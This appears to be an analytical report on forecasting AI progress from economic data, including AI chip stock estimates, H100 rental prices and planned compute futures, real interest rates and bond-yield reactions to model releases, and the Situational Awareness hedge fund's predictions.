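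So the record of all large projects is probably too pessimistic for a building with its roof on, and more relevant to a campus that still needs a power supply. Epoch AI uses narrower reference classes to estimate when the next Horinger building will open. Earlier buildings there took about two years from the start of the shell to full operation, and a similar building in Wuhu took an estimated 550 days. Averaging the two gives an opening date of February 2028. Two sites are a small sample, but their buildings are much more similar to the next Horinger building than dams and Olympic Games are.

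Forecasters should heavily discount announced projects that aren't under construction. In May 2026, projects in operation made up only 7.46% of the 731 billion yuan that Inner Mongolia plans to invest in computing, according to Trivium China (2026). The figure shows how little of a regional plan may be operating, but it isn't an on-time rate, because much of the rest isn't due yet.

### The compute forecast in *AI 2027*

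In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within about three years. The accompanying *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projected that the world's stock of AI chips would grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027.

Dean started from the main bottlenecks in chip production, packaging and memory. Suppliers were planning to expand both by about 60% a year. Dean expected them to beat those plans and double capacity each year, but divided that growth by 1.2 because the chips were getting harder to make. On this forecast, chip production would grow about 1.65-fold a year. The chips themselves would also improve 1.35-fold a year, so total computing capacity would grow about 2.2-fold a year.

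Dean forecast 18 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's January 2026 count was over 15 million, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The count included Nvidia figures only through October, so the forecast was close. But Dean may have started too high and underestimated growth, with the two errors cancelling out. The forecast had the stock starting 2025 at 8.5 million and roughly doubling. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that it tripled, implying that it started the year at only a little over 5 million.

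It is too early to score the figure for 2027, and extending simple trends gives different answers. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total stock has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Extending that from 15 million gives 163 million at the end of 2027. But You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* puts growth in the computing power of chips sold each quarter at only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If 10 million H100-equivalents were added in 2025, that trend adds 25 million in 2026 and 62.5 million in 2027, for a total of about 102 million. The lower total, which almost exactly matches Dean's forecast, is more believable because the stock can't keep growing 3.3-fold a year for long when yearly additions grow only 2.5-fold.

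### Asking people who know

Investors can learn what satellite images don't show by asking suppliers and customers, which is called a channel check. They can also pay an expert network, a company that arranges conversations with industry specialists, usually for an hourly fee. A cooling engineer could tell them how long it takes to fit out a data hall. A former memory salesperson could say whether customers are placing the same order with two suppliers, which happens in shortages and makes demand look higher than it is.

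The law limits what these specialists can pass on. In the United States, trading on nonpublic information that is important to investors is generally illegal if someone breached a duty by sharing or using it. Analysts may still combine public facts with minor private ones to reach a valuable conclusion, an approach they call the mosaic theory. In December 2010 prosecutors charged several consultants for an expert network called Primary Global Research with leaking company secrets. One had managed supply chains at the chip designer AMD and another was an account manager at TSMC, and both pleaded guilty. Unpublished order totals from TSMC would be very useful for forecasting chip supply, but a fund can't safely buy them.

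AI laboratories reveal little about how many chips they use or how large their training runs are. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* notes, so even a complete list of chip owners wouldn't show how many chips they use. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's chips from the megawatts it adds each year, assuming that the mix matches what Nvidia was selling, according to its *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Satellite images don't show who rents a data center either. SpaceX's Colossus 1 in Memphis now serves Anthropic, and the change of tenant may not have changed anything visible on the roof.

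### From computing capacity to capability

A laboratory divides its chips between training new models, running research experiments and serving users. Epoch AI's estimates for five leading developers combine all these uses, because outsiders can't separate them. Dean projected that by the end of 2027 the leading company would devote about 20% of its computing to training runs, 20% to outside customers, 35% to experiments, 20% to generating training data, and most of the rest to running AIs that do research. He based these shares on the events of the scenario and warned that they were far more speculative than his forecast of chip supply.

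Algorithmic efficiency is just as hard to observe. It measures how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing, and it improves when researchers find better training methods or data. Its effect multiplies with the others:

effective training compute = total compute × share used for training × algorithmic efficiency.

Suppose a forecaster knows that a laboratory's total computing capacity will triple in a year. If the share used for training falls by half and efficiency improves 1.5-fold, effective training compute grows by a factor of 2.25. If the share rises by half and efficiency improves fourfold, the growth factor is 18. The two results differ by a factor of eight, even though the forecast of total capacity is correct in both cases.

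*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) found that computing capacity had grown mostly on schedule in the first year of the *AI 2027* scenario, but that progress across all the scenario's quantitative predictions was at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, the scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, would reach 85% by mid-2025, and the actual best was 74.5%. The group now says that most of its uncertainty about AI timelines comes from how much capability a given amount of computing will produce. It also estimated, though it was very unsure, that no leading company had carried out a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. If so, the largest training run hardly grew in 2025, even though the world's stock of AI chips roughly tripled.

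## Rental prices and futures for AI chips

Many AI companies rent chips from cloud providers by the hour. The rent for a common chip such as Nvidia's H100 is the closest thing AI has to an oil price. It shows how much people will pay to use computing capacity, whereas a count of chips shows only how much capacity exists.

Rental prices for AI chips were hard to find until recently. In September 2025 a customer had to describe what it wanted and wait for a vendor to quote a price, according to Bloomberg's *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute Just Like Oil* (2025). Startups now publish rental indices. Silicon Data combines prices from cloud providers, data centres and private rentals into a standard hourly rate for each model of chip, as 杨 explains in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本*. Its rival Ornn uses only completed rentals, according to Markets Media's *Compute Becomes Currency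 of the AI Age* (2026). A third firm, Compute Desk, adjusts prices from private transactions for location and configuration.

An index has to treat all chips of one model as the same product, though they aren't quite identical. Transformer's *Will bets on price of compute help or harm AI economy* cites research by Silicon Data in which the performance of rented Nvidia chips varied by as much as 38%. A cloud provider can also report a high chip price while secretly discounting storage in the same deal. An index built on smaller cloud companies' rentals also leaves out the private contracts of the biggest AI companies.

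### What an H100 has cost to rent

Good rental figures for 2023 are scarce. The price of buying an H100 rose from about $25,000 to over $40,000 during that year's chip shortage, according to *AI Token Futures Market* (2026).

The table gives later rents per chip per hour. The figures for 2024 and 2025 are Silicon Data medians from *A Defaultable-Commodity Framework for Compute Capacity Contracts* (2026). The others are computing prices used in three AI papers: *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026), *Spotlight* (2026) and *AquiLLM* (2026). "Spot" rentals are cheaper because the provider can take the chip back at short notice.

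| Date | Type of seller | H100 rent |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2024 | Online marketplaces | $2.58 |
| Second half of 2025 | Online marketplaces | $1.95 |
| June 2026 | Online marketplace (Vast.ai) | $1.87 |
| June 2026 | Amazon, Google and Microsoft, spot | $2.87 |
| June 2026 | Amazon, Google and Microsoft, on demand | $10.08 |
| September 2026 | Specialist clouds, on demand | $2.00–3.50 |
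| September 2026 | Largest clouds, on demand | $7–11 |

Marketplace rents fell by 24% in a year and then seem to have levelled off. The June figure is a listing on one marketplace, although five others were within 7% of it. It was very close to the hourly cost of owning an H100. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* calculates that cost as $1.89 by spreading the purchase price over the chip's life and adding electricity.

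*Puro-2B* (2026), a paper from August, uses a reference rent of $3.25, 74% more than the $1.87 in June's paper. The two figures probably come from different parts of the market, with different sellers, so the gap is not good evidence that rents rose in those two months.

### The planned futures and the delay

CME Group (2026), whose exchanges also trade oil and corn futures, announced in May that it would launch futures on Silicon Data's indices, and in August it set the launch for 5 October. *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* (Dina, 2026) describes two contracts, one for the H100 and one for the newer B200. Each settles in cash and covers one chip's rent for a month, or 730 hours (*From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute*, 2026).

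Suppose a startup will need 100 H100s in March and buys 100 contracts at $2.20 an hour. If the index averages $2.80 that month, the startup receives

$0.60 × 730 × 100 = $43,800,

which makes up for the higher rent. If the index averages $1.80, it loses $29,200 on the contracts but pays less rent. The hedge fails if the startup's own rent moves differently from the index, a danger that traders call basis risk.

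Other exchanges have similar plans. Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, chose Ornn's index. Architect Financial Technologies and Nodal Exchange both chose Compute Desk's.

In August the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these exchanges, published a *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), with 60 days for replies. Many of its questions concern manipulation. A company that rents out chips might be able to move an index by changing its posted price, or by shifting capacity into or out of a marketplace that the index covers. The CFTC also understood that most of the market's economic value is in private agreements, and it asked whether a contract should settle on prices that the regulator can't check.

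CME's head, Terrence Duffy, objected that the CFTC's review was taking so long when the prediction market Kalshi already offered a similar product (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*). In September, The Information's *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* reported that CME wouldn't have approval by early October. A separate review of two rental futures, presumably CME's, was due to run until 9 November (EconoTimes, 2026, *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures*). By the end of October, the CFTC had received more than 100 responses and exchanges were still preparing to launch (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*). Even if trading began on 9 November, the contracts would have less than four weeks of prices by 5 December 2026.

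The newsletter *Compute Becomes Brent* (2026) reported that Polymarket, a prediction market like Kalshi, handled its first large institutional trade on Ornn's index in June. Silicon Data also publishes forward curves, which are estimates of rents up to 36 months ahead. The trading and the curves are too recent to provide a useful track record.

### Futures prices for things people can store

For a good that is easy to store, traders can work out what the futures price should be without forecasting anything. The formula is

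*F* = *S* × e^((*r* + *c* − *y*)*T*),

where *F* is the futures price, *S* is today's price, *r* is the interest rate, *c* is the yearly cost of storage as a share of the price, and *T* is the number of years. The last term, *y*, is the convenience yield, or the benefit of having the good to hand. A refinery with oil in its tanks, for example, can keep running when a delivery is late.

If oil is $80 a barrel, with annual rates of 4% for interest, 6% for storage and 3% for the convenience yield, the one-year futures price should be 80 × e^0.07, or $85.80. If it were $95, a trader could borrow $80, buy a barrel, store it for a year and deliver it. Interest and storage would bring the total cost to $88.41, leaving a certain profit of $6.59. Traders would keep doing this until the profit disappeared. If the futures price were too low, companies with oil in storage could sell it and buy it back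 through futures, but they would lose the convenience of having it on hand, so futures can trade well below today's price when inventories are low.

Gold is cheap to store and there is plenty of it, so its futures price is roughly today's price plus interest. The futures price contains almost no separate forecast of gold's later price.

None of this works for an hour on a chip, because the hour can't be stored. If a data centre leaves an H100 idle tonight, that hour is lost, so nobody can buy cheap hours in December and deliver them in March. 杨 cites a recent study, apparently Bandi's *(Early) AI Compute Asset Pricing* (2026), for the point that the usual formula can't simply be applied to computing. A trader can buy the chip itself and so get all its future hours, but that only links the chip's purchase price to the rents expected over its whole life. It doesn't determine the rent for any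 one month.

### Why electricity is a better model

Electricity is also hard to store in large amounts, so its futures price depends directly on what people expect:

futures price = expected price + risk premium.

*Futures pricing in electricity markets based on stable CARMA spot models* (2012) defines the risk premium as the futures price minus the predicted price. It can be positive or negative, depending on whether buyers or sellers are keener to avoid risk. Suppose everyone expects H100s to rent for $2.00 an hour next year. Data-centre owners with large debts may accept $1.80 to be sure of their income, and speculators will want that discount for taking the risk. The premium is then −$0.20, and anyone who read the futures price as a forecast would underestimate the rent traders expect by 10%.

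The premium is hard to measure even once the actual rent is known. If that rent is $2.10, the $0.30 gap between it and the futures price combines the premium with the forecasting error, and an outsider sees only the total. *Unifying the theory of storage and the risk premium* (2020) discusses this problem in studies of electricity. Averaging over many contracts helps if the errors cancel out, but chip futures don't yet have enough past contracts for this.

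Electricity futures are a discouraging precedent for forecasters. *On the spot-futures no-arbitrage relations in commodity markets* (2015) cites earlier work in which they predicted later prices rather poorly, though next-day contracts in Germany were more accurate. Oil futures have done better over long horizons, but only in more recent data.

### Scoring a forecast of H100 rents

*A Defaultable-Commodity Framework* includes a worked forecast for the fourth quarter of 2026. It starts from the $2.58 rent of late 2024 and assumes a continuous decline of 25% a year, which gives $1.57 after two years. It also allows a 16% chance that the H100 will by then count as an older, cheaper class of chip renting for $1.04. The weighted average is

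0.84 × $1.57 + 0.16 × $1.04 = $1.49.

For a contract with a specific cloud provider, the paper lowers this to $1.37 to allow for the risk that the provider fails. The higher figure is the one to compare with a market index.

The quarter isn't over, but the no-change forecast from the same starting point is $2.58, so the model's forecast will be closer if marketplace rents average less than about $2.04. At June's rent of $1.87, the model's forecast would be 20% too low and the no-change forecast 38% too high. This comparison favors the model because the paper came out in June 2026, when most of the two years had passed. A no-change forecast made that month would have been $1.87, and the model's forecast will be closer than that only if rents drop below $1.68.

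The paper also tests the method on Nvidia's older A100 chip, which rented for about $3.00 in early 2023 and $1.62 in early 2026. The method gives $1.53, about 6% too low. A no-change forecast would have been 85% too high, while a plain 25% yearly decline gives $1.42, about 12% too low. Most of the method's improvement over the no-change forecast therefore comes from assuming that old chips lose value. The test also isn't fully independent, because the method's timing for the stages of a chip's life is based partly on the A100's history.

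Another reason for doubt is that the paper attributes much of the fall in H100 rents to oversupply rather than ageing. If that is right, rents won't necessarily keep falling at the same rate once demand catches up.

### What a change in rents could mean

Chip rents can fall even while AI is progressing, because they depend on supply as well as demand, and newer chips can make older ones less valuable. Suppose a B200 does 2.5 times as much work as an H100 and rents for $4.00 an hour. A customer who can use either chip should pay no more than $1.60 an hour for the H100. If the B200's rent drops to $3.00, that limit falls to $1.20, even if total spending on AI has doubled.

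The table shows which other data would help to separate the main explanations.

| Cause | H100 rent | Total computing used | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker demand for AI | Falls | Falls | More idle chips of every generation |
| New supply of chips | Falls | Rises | A jump in chip counts |
| Better chips | Falls | Rises | Customers move to the newer chips |
| More useful models | Rises | Rises | Faster revenue growth at AI companies |
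| Shortage of power | Rises | Stays flat or falls | Dearer electricity and chips waiting for a connection |

The most helpful data to add to rental prices is the amount of computing that customers use. Changes in demand move rents and use in the same direction, while changes in supply move them in opposite directions. This distinction is less useful when nearly every chip is busy, because use can't rise much however strong demand becomes. Analysts would then need electricity prices and data on delayed sites to tell a surge in demand from a power shortage. They would also need this data by region, since Billimoria and Byers (2026) find in *Bits-to-Watts* that the value of computing varies widely by place and time.

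*The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) estimates how much of a rise in chip rents came from cryptocurrency mining rather than general AI demand. After people began using cheap graphics chips to mine a cryptocurrency called Pearl, the share of those chips in use on Vast.ai rose from about 57% to 94%, and their rents rose by 38%. Over the same period, rents rose by 15% for H100s and H200s, which miners used much less. The paper subtracts the 15% from the 38% and attributes the remaining 23 percentage points to mining. That is right only if both groups' rents would have risen by the same percentage without mining. The paper attributes the 15% rise to general AI demand, but a shortage of data-centre chips would have had the same effect.

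The price of tokens, the units of text by which developers pay for AI models' work, can fall while demand is strong, at least among the heaviest users. Citadel Securities' *Elastic Expectations* (2026) describes a decline in token prices as customers switched to cheaper models. Yet in July, AI spending per employee rose by nearly 50% at the 1% of firms that spend the most.

### Questions a futures curve could help answer

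A futures curve shows the prices agreed today for later dates. If H100 and B200 futures traded heavily, their curves would be most useful for questions about the business of computing. High B200 prices for 2028 would suggest that traders expected the chip shortage to last. The slope of the H100 curve would show how fast they expected the chip to lose value, which matters to lenders who hold chips as collateral. Forecasters would need to adjust both readings for the risk premium.

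Sudden moves in futures prices would be easier to interpret than the price levels, because the risk premium probably changes little in a day. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released an efficient model in January 2025, technology shares fell on doubts about how many chips AI would need. A futures curve would have shown whether traders also expected chip rental prices to fall, and for how long.

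Chip futures would be much less useful for forecasting what AI systems will be able to do. Rents in 2028 could be high because models had become extremely useful, or because developers needed far more chips for each small improvement. The published forward curves also stop after three years, whereas share prices and long-term bond yields depend on what investors expect to happen decades from now.

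## What share prices and interest rates say about when advanced AI arrives

Several economists have tried to infer from share and long-term bond prices when investors expect AI to transform the economy.

### From a share price to a growth rate

Suppose the stock market values a company at $1 trillion, and this year it produced $20 billion of cash for its shareholders. Investors want a return of 8% a year, so a dollar that arrives in *t* years is worth 1/1.08^*t* today. Assume that the cash grows at some rate *h* for ten years and by 3% a year after that. In billions of dollars, the price then implies

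1,000 = 20 × (*x* + *x*² + … + *x*¹⁰) + 20 × *x*¹⁰ × 1.03 / (0.08 − 0.03), where *x* = (1 + *h*) / 1.08.

The last term is the value of all the cash after year ten. The equation holds when *h* is about 14%, which means yearly cash grows from $20 billion to $76 billion by year ten. About 72% of the company's value comes from the years after year ten.

If investors require a return of only 7%, growth of 11% is enough to justify the same price. As with the invented chipmaker, an analyst can't use the price alone to separate the growth investors expect from the return they require. This is a particular problem for AI, because an economic boom would probably raise both, and a higher required return lowers share prices.

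### How much revenue the spending needs

In June 2024 David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, did a similar calculation for the whole AI industry. He started with the $150 billion annual rate that Nvidia's data-centre sales were expected to reach by the end of that year. He doubled it because chips are only about half the cost of running a data centre, then doubled it again so that the companies selling AI services could keep a 50% gross margin. This brought the revenue needed to $600 billion. Even with generous guesses about what the big technology companies were earning from AI, he found that revenue fell about $500 billion short.

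The same multiplication for 2026, using Goldman Sachs's projection of $371 billion for Nvidia, gives about $1.5 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined run rate of about $105 billion in August. Other companies also earn money from AI, but no one has identified another $1 trillion in AI revenue.

The comparison is harsher than it should be during a boom, because it sets the lifetime cost of the chips against a single year of revenue. If chips last five years, those bought in 2026 need to bring in about $300 billion a year. The full $1.5 trillion a year is necessary only once companies have bought that many chips five years running. By the same reasoning Cahn's $600 billion becomes $120 billion a year, and OpenAI and Anthropic alone had nearly reached that two years later. (Their revenue also has to pay for the chips of 2025 and 2026.)

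Revenue of $1.5 trillion would be a little over 1% of the world economy. That is enormous for one industry, but AI could earn it without changing the economy's growth rate much. So heavy spending on data centres doesn't show that investors expect more than a very successful product. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* looked at every analyst report he could find and concluded that even the optimists were valuing AI as a fairly ordinary extension of computers and the internet.

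### The argument from interest rates

In January 2023 the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish published *AGI and the EMH* on the same forum. AGI is artificial general intelligence, and the EMH is the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect all public information. They looked at real interest rates, which are interest rates minus inflation. Anyone can see long-term real rates in the market yields of TIPS, US government bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices.

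Their argument is that people who expect to be much richer have little reason to save, and neither do people who expect to be dead. Either way fewer people lend, and borrowers have to offer a higher rate. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, should therefore raise long-term real rates whether it goes well or badly. The standard formula is

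*r* = *ρ* + *σg*,

where *r* is the real rate, *ρ* is impatience (including the chance of death), *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *σ* measures how much people dislike uneven consumption over time. With *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%. Growth of 30%, a common definition of explosive growth, gives 31%.

Nobody is certain of 30% growth, though, and a modest chance of it has a much smaller effect than one might guess. Suppose there is a 10% chance that growth jumps to 30% immediately and stays there, and otherwise it remains at 2%. Average growth is 4.8%, so the formula seems to give a real rate of 5.8%. But a bond's price depends on how much its owner will value the money. After 30 years of explosive growth people would be about 2,600 times richer, and one more dollar would mean almost nothing to them. A bond paying $1 in 30 years is therefore worth

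(1 / 1.01³⁰) × (0.9 / 1.02³⁰ + 0.1 / 1.3³⁰) = $0.369,

compared with $0.410 if there is no chance of a boom. The price falls by 10%, and spread over 30 years that raises the yearly rate only from 3.0% to 3.4%. Extinction has nearly the same effect, since the payment is worthless then too.

The table repeats this for other probabilities. It shows the rise in the real rate in percentage points.

| Chance that explosive growth starts now | 10-year bond | 30-year bond |
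|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 25% | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 6.5 | 2.4 |

Real rates can easily move by a percentage point in a year for reasons unrelated to AI. They can be evidence against a high probability of imminent explosive growth, but they are too noisy to tell a 10% chance from no chance.

Chow and colleagues used a fuller version of this model, in which transformative AI has some chance of arriving each year. They took the probabilities from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who put the chance at 2% a year until 2030, rising to 4% a year by the late 2030s. They also assumed a 15% chance that it would be misaligned and kill everyone. The model's 30-year real rate was 5.9%, against 2.8% with no transformative AI. A 50% chance of transformative AI by 2032 would have added 6.5 points, and a 50% chance by 2027 would have added 13. Raising the chance of misalignment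 from 0% to 100% moved the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

The actual 30-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, up from below zero in March. In autumn 2021, Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%. No real rate in their data had ever exceeded 5%. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or investors were badly wrong.

They also tested the formula against data from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, where higher real rates were followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. On that pattern, a 10-year American rate of 1.6% predicts growth of 2.6% a year. The evidence is weaker than the number of data points on their graphs suggests, because inflation-linked bonds have existed for only a few decades, the ten-year periods overlap, and the four economies tend to grow together. For extinction, they had to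 rely on data about individuals. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. This supports the claim that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but it is only indirect evidence about the bond market.

### Real rates in 2026

Real rates are now much higher. The 10-year rate was 2.91% on 2 December (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026), and the 30-year rate reached 3.02% in August (Kotok, *The Scott Bessent Trade*, 2026). The arithmetic behind the table would imply about a one in three chance of explosive growth or extinction if AI explained all of the 1.4-point rise in the 30-year rate since the end of 2022, and about a one in ten chance if AI explained a quarter of it.

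Nobody knows how much of the rise in bond yields to attribute to AI. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) shows that most of the rise in 10-year yields since February was in real rates, so fear of inflation isn't the main cause. A strategist at JPMorgan Private Bank thinks investors may be expecting an AI productivity boom (Yasmin, 2026, *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*). *Why the surge in bond yields could be a positive* (Phillips, 2026) finds that stronger growth expectations were the main driver by one measure.

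But AI can raise interest rates even if nobody expects it to transform the economy, because companies are borrowing so much to build data centres, and this would be true even if the data centres turned out to be a waste of money. By mid-August, companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had sold almost $220 billion of bonds in 2026, twice as much as in all of 2025, according to *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026). Meanwhile, the US government was running a deficit of about $1.9 trillion, and investors expected central banks to raise rates. In *Booms, Bombs and Bonds* (2026), Krugman's best guess was that rates had risen mainly because of the AI investment boom, reinforced by the war with Iran.

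A 30-year rate of 3.02% is also close to the 2.8% that the model of Chow and colleagues predicts with *no* transformative AI. They knew that the model's rates were generally too high, so they relied on the difference between its two results. Still, someone who takes the model at face value should find nothing unusual in today's rates.

### Bond yields when new models come out

One way to separate AI's effect on interest rates from other influences is to look at the weeks when AI news arrives. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) does this for major models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Its July 2026 revision covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. The interest-rate argument predicts that yields would rise after each release if it led investors to expect faster growth.

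Yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks after the release. To see whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi measured yields around 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. In a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release, random dates produced a result this extreme about 4% of the time, after a correction for testing many bonds. With 30 days on each side, they did so 13% of the time, too often to rule out luck.

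They then split the releases by how forecasts moved on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. It has a long-running question about when the first general AI will arrive. The median forecast moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 releases where the forecast moved earlier. Random dates matched that fall less than 1% of the time in the shorter window and 4% in the longer one. A second test, which kept the release dates and shifted the yields in time, gave weaker evidence, with figures of 3% and 12%.

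The finding holds when any one release is removed, but not when certain pairs or trios are. An earlier version of the study covered only 2023 and 2024, so the 2025 releases are a partial test on new data. Yields fell again around the good-news releases of 2025, though one year is too short for a precise estimate. Yields rose strongly during 2026 while companies kept releasing better models, so other forces can easily outweigh any effect that releases have.

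The choice of companies matters as well. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Daniel Björkegren found that yields *rose* by roughly 0.1 points around the typical release of a model that anyone can download. For open and closed models combined, the effect was hard to distinguish from zero. Investors may believe that open and closed models have different consequences. Or the patterns may be due to chance, because the sample is a few dozen dates in a busy period for the bond market.

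If the fall in yields is real, then in the simplest model investors expect less growth or a smaller chance of something extreme, such as extinction or an end to scarcity. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that each release would have to lower expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to 1.5 points of growth or 2.9 points of yearly probability. It is hard to believe that a run of better AI models convinced investors of either, and Andrews and Farboodi look for other explanations.

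Economists don't seem to agree yet on whether advanced AI would raise or lower interest rates. Rates could fall if the gains from AI go to people who own shares, while the people who buy safe bonds worry about their wages and save more. In a model along these lines by Caleb Maresca, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% and the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. In Maresca's earlier model, from *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), rates rise because people save to own a larger share of the future AI economy and will lend only at a high return.

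Another explanation, from *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* by Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron, is that faster growth makes government debt safer because it raises tax revenue much more than spending. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would raise the debt's value by $1.3 trillion and lower yields by about 0.7 percentage points. Yields fell by an average of 0.066 percentage points in the three days around a release, which by their estimate would correspond to about 0.01 percentage points of extra growth. The same fall in yields can therefore imply slower growth in one model and faster growth in another. If the fiscal explanation were right, insurance against an American default should have become cheaper, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in its price.

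### Can investors bet on a transformed world?

All of this assumes that somebody would correct the price if it were wrong. Chow and colleagues argued that if real rates needed to rise by 3 percentage points, investors who bet on that could make about $1 trillion from long-term US government bonds alone, and doubted that professional traders would pass up so much money.

Traders can only profit from a mispricing if they think about when advanced AI will arrive, and few seem to have done so in 2023. A small group that is right can't move a market of many trillions of dollars far, because it has limited capital and other investors will take the opposite side. Its capital can grow as its bets pay off, but that takes years when the bets concern the 2040s. At least one hedge fund, Situational Awareness, has since set out to profit from the belief that markets underestimate AI.

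*No the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* objects more fundamentally that a bet on transformative AI ties up an investor's money until the money is useless, "either because you're dead, or because you're so rich that it hardly matters". It argues that someone who expects such a world should spend more now, but that no single person can spend enough to move interest rates. Chow and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. An investor only has to wait until other investors start expecting the transformation. If rates rose by 3 points, a fund holding long-term inflation-linked bonds would lose about 60% of its value, and someone betting against the fund would profit while money could still buy something. The bet fails only if AI takes over before the market has time to react.

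That reply is a good one for investors who expect others to agree with them within a few years. It is weaker for someone who expects transformation in 2045 and thinks nobody else will notice until 2043, since they would have to pay interest on the borrowed bonds for 17 years. A bet on rising real rates made at the end of 2022 would have earned roughly 28% by August 2026, before borrowing costs, though perhaps for reasons unrelated to AI.

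Other forces on interest rates make it hard to infer a small probability of explosive growth from them, as the table showed, but they matter less when the probability is large. Ageing populations and government deficits might move real rates by a percentage point or two, whereas a 50% chance of explosive growth within five years should move them by about 13 points.

Share prices may miss much of the profit from AI because it could go to companies that ordinary investors can't buy. OpenAI is still private, and Anthropic listed only in November 2026. Share prices also can't reflect the risk of extinction as interest rates might. Even so, chipmakers have been a better bet on AI than bonds. Chow and colleagues mentioned a possible return of 162% from a fund that magnifies the gain when rates rise. A critic quoted in *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* replied that Nvidia's shares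 had already risen about 161% in less than a year.

Interest rates avoid the problem of unlisted companies because they depend on what everyone expects to consume. But consumption isn't a single thing, and Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects to treating economic growth as if it were. People who expect to be rich have less reason to save if AI only makes existing goods cheaper, but if it also leads to a treatment that adds 20 healthy years of life, they may want to save everything they can to pay for it.

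### Is the market a separate opinion?

Chow and colleagues called their argument the best existing outside view on when AI will arrive. It would deserve that description if bond traders had information that other forecasters lacked. Traders sometimes do have such information. In 1954, after news of hydrogen bomb tests, shares in lithium producers rose by 461%, while shares in producers of what Chow and colleagues call "other radioactive metals" stayed flat. Presumably somebody who knew that the bomb contained lithium was buying. That fact was secret, but the economist Armen Alchian worked it out from the share prices.

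Nobody knows how far AI will have advanced by 2045. Employees of AI companies know about unreleased models, and some of that knowledge may have leaked, since yields in Andrews and Farboodi's study started falling 10 to 15 days before releases. But such leaks would only tell traders about the next model a few weeks early. Otherwise, traders read the same announcements, benchmark scores and forecasts as everybody else. Changes in 10-year Treasury yields around releases had a rank correlation of 0.50 with changes in the Metaculus date over the shorter window, but only 0.15 over the longer one.

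The market is therefore closer to a money-weighted average of public opinion than to an independent forecast. Someone who takes the median of several AI surveys and then treats low interest rates as independent confirmation is probably counting many of the same opinions twice. Having money at stake gives investors a reason to be careful, but Chan and colleagues found that investors in fast-growing companies mostly paid high prices after the growth had happened.

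Interest rates are still a useful check on extreme views. Under the simple model, an even chance of explosive growth starting almost immediately would put 10-year real rates above 9%, but they are below 3%. A one-in-twenty chance is compatible with current rates. Someone who thinks the chance is even has to explain the gap, and they may have a good explanation, such as Maresca's.

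## The Situational Awareness hedge fund

The hedge fund Situational Awareness is named after an essay that its founder, Leopold Aschenbrenner, published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI for about a year on how to control AI systems much smarter than people, until the company fired him that April. In the essay, he argued that AI could do the work of AI researchers by 2027 and gave figures, with dates, for the computing power, money and electricity this would take. He launched the fund at about the same time to bet on those predictions, though he had not managed money before.

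### The essay's predictions

Aschenbrenner mostly extended trends. In the Situational Awareness chapter *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, he estimated that the computing power used to train leading models had grown about 3.2-fold a year, and that better algorithms had contributed a similar yearly gain. Together, the two trends raise effective training compute about tenfold a year. His figures for spending and electrical power are in *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*. The table compares his main predictions with the position in early December 2026.

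| Prediction | Date | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training cluster has about 1 million H100-equivalents | 2026 | Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million |
| World AI investment of about $500 billion a year | 2026 | Too low; about $1 trillion |
| The year's new AI chips need power equal to 5% of US electricity | 2026 | About right (4.5% on a rough estimate) |
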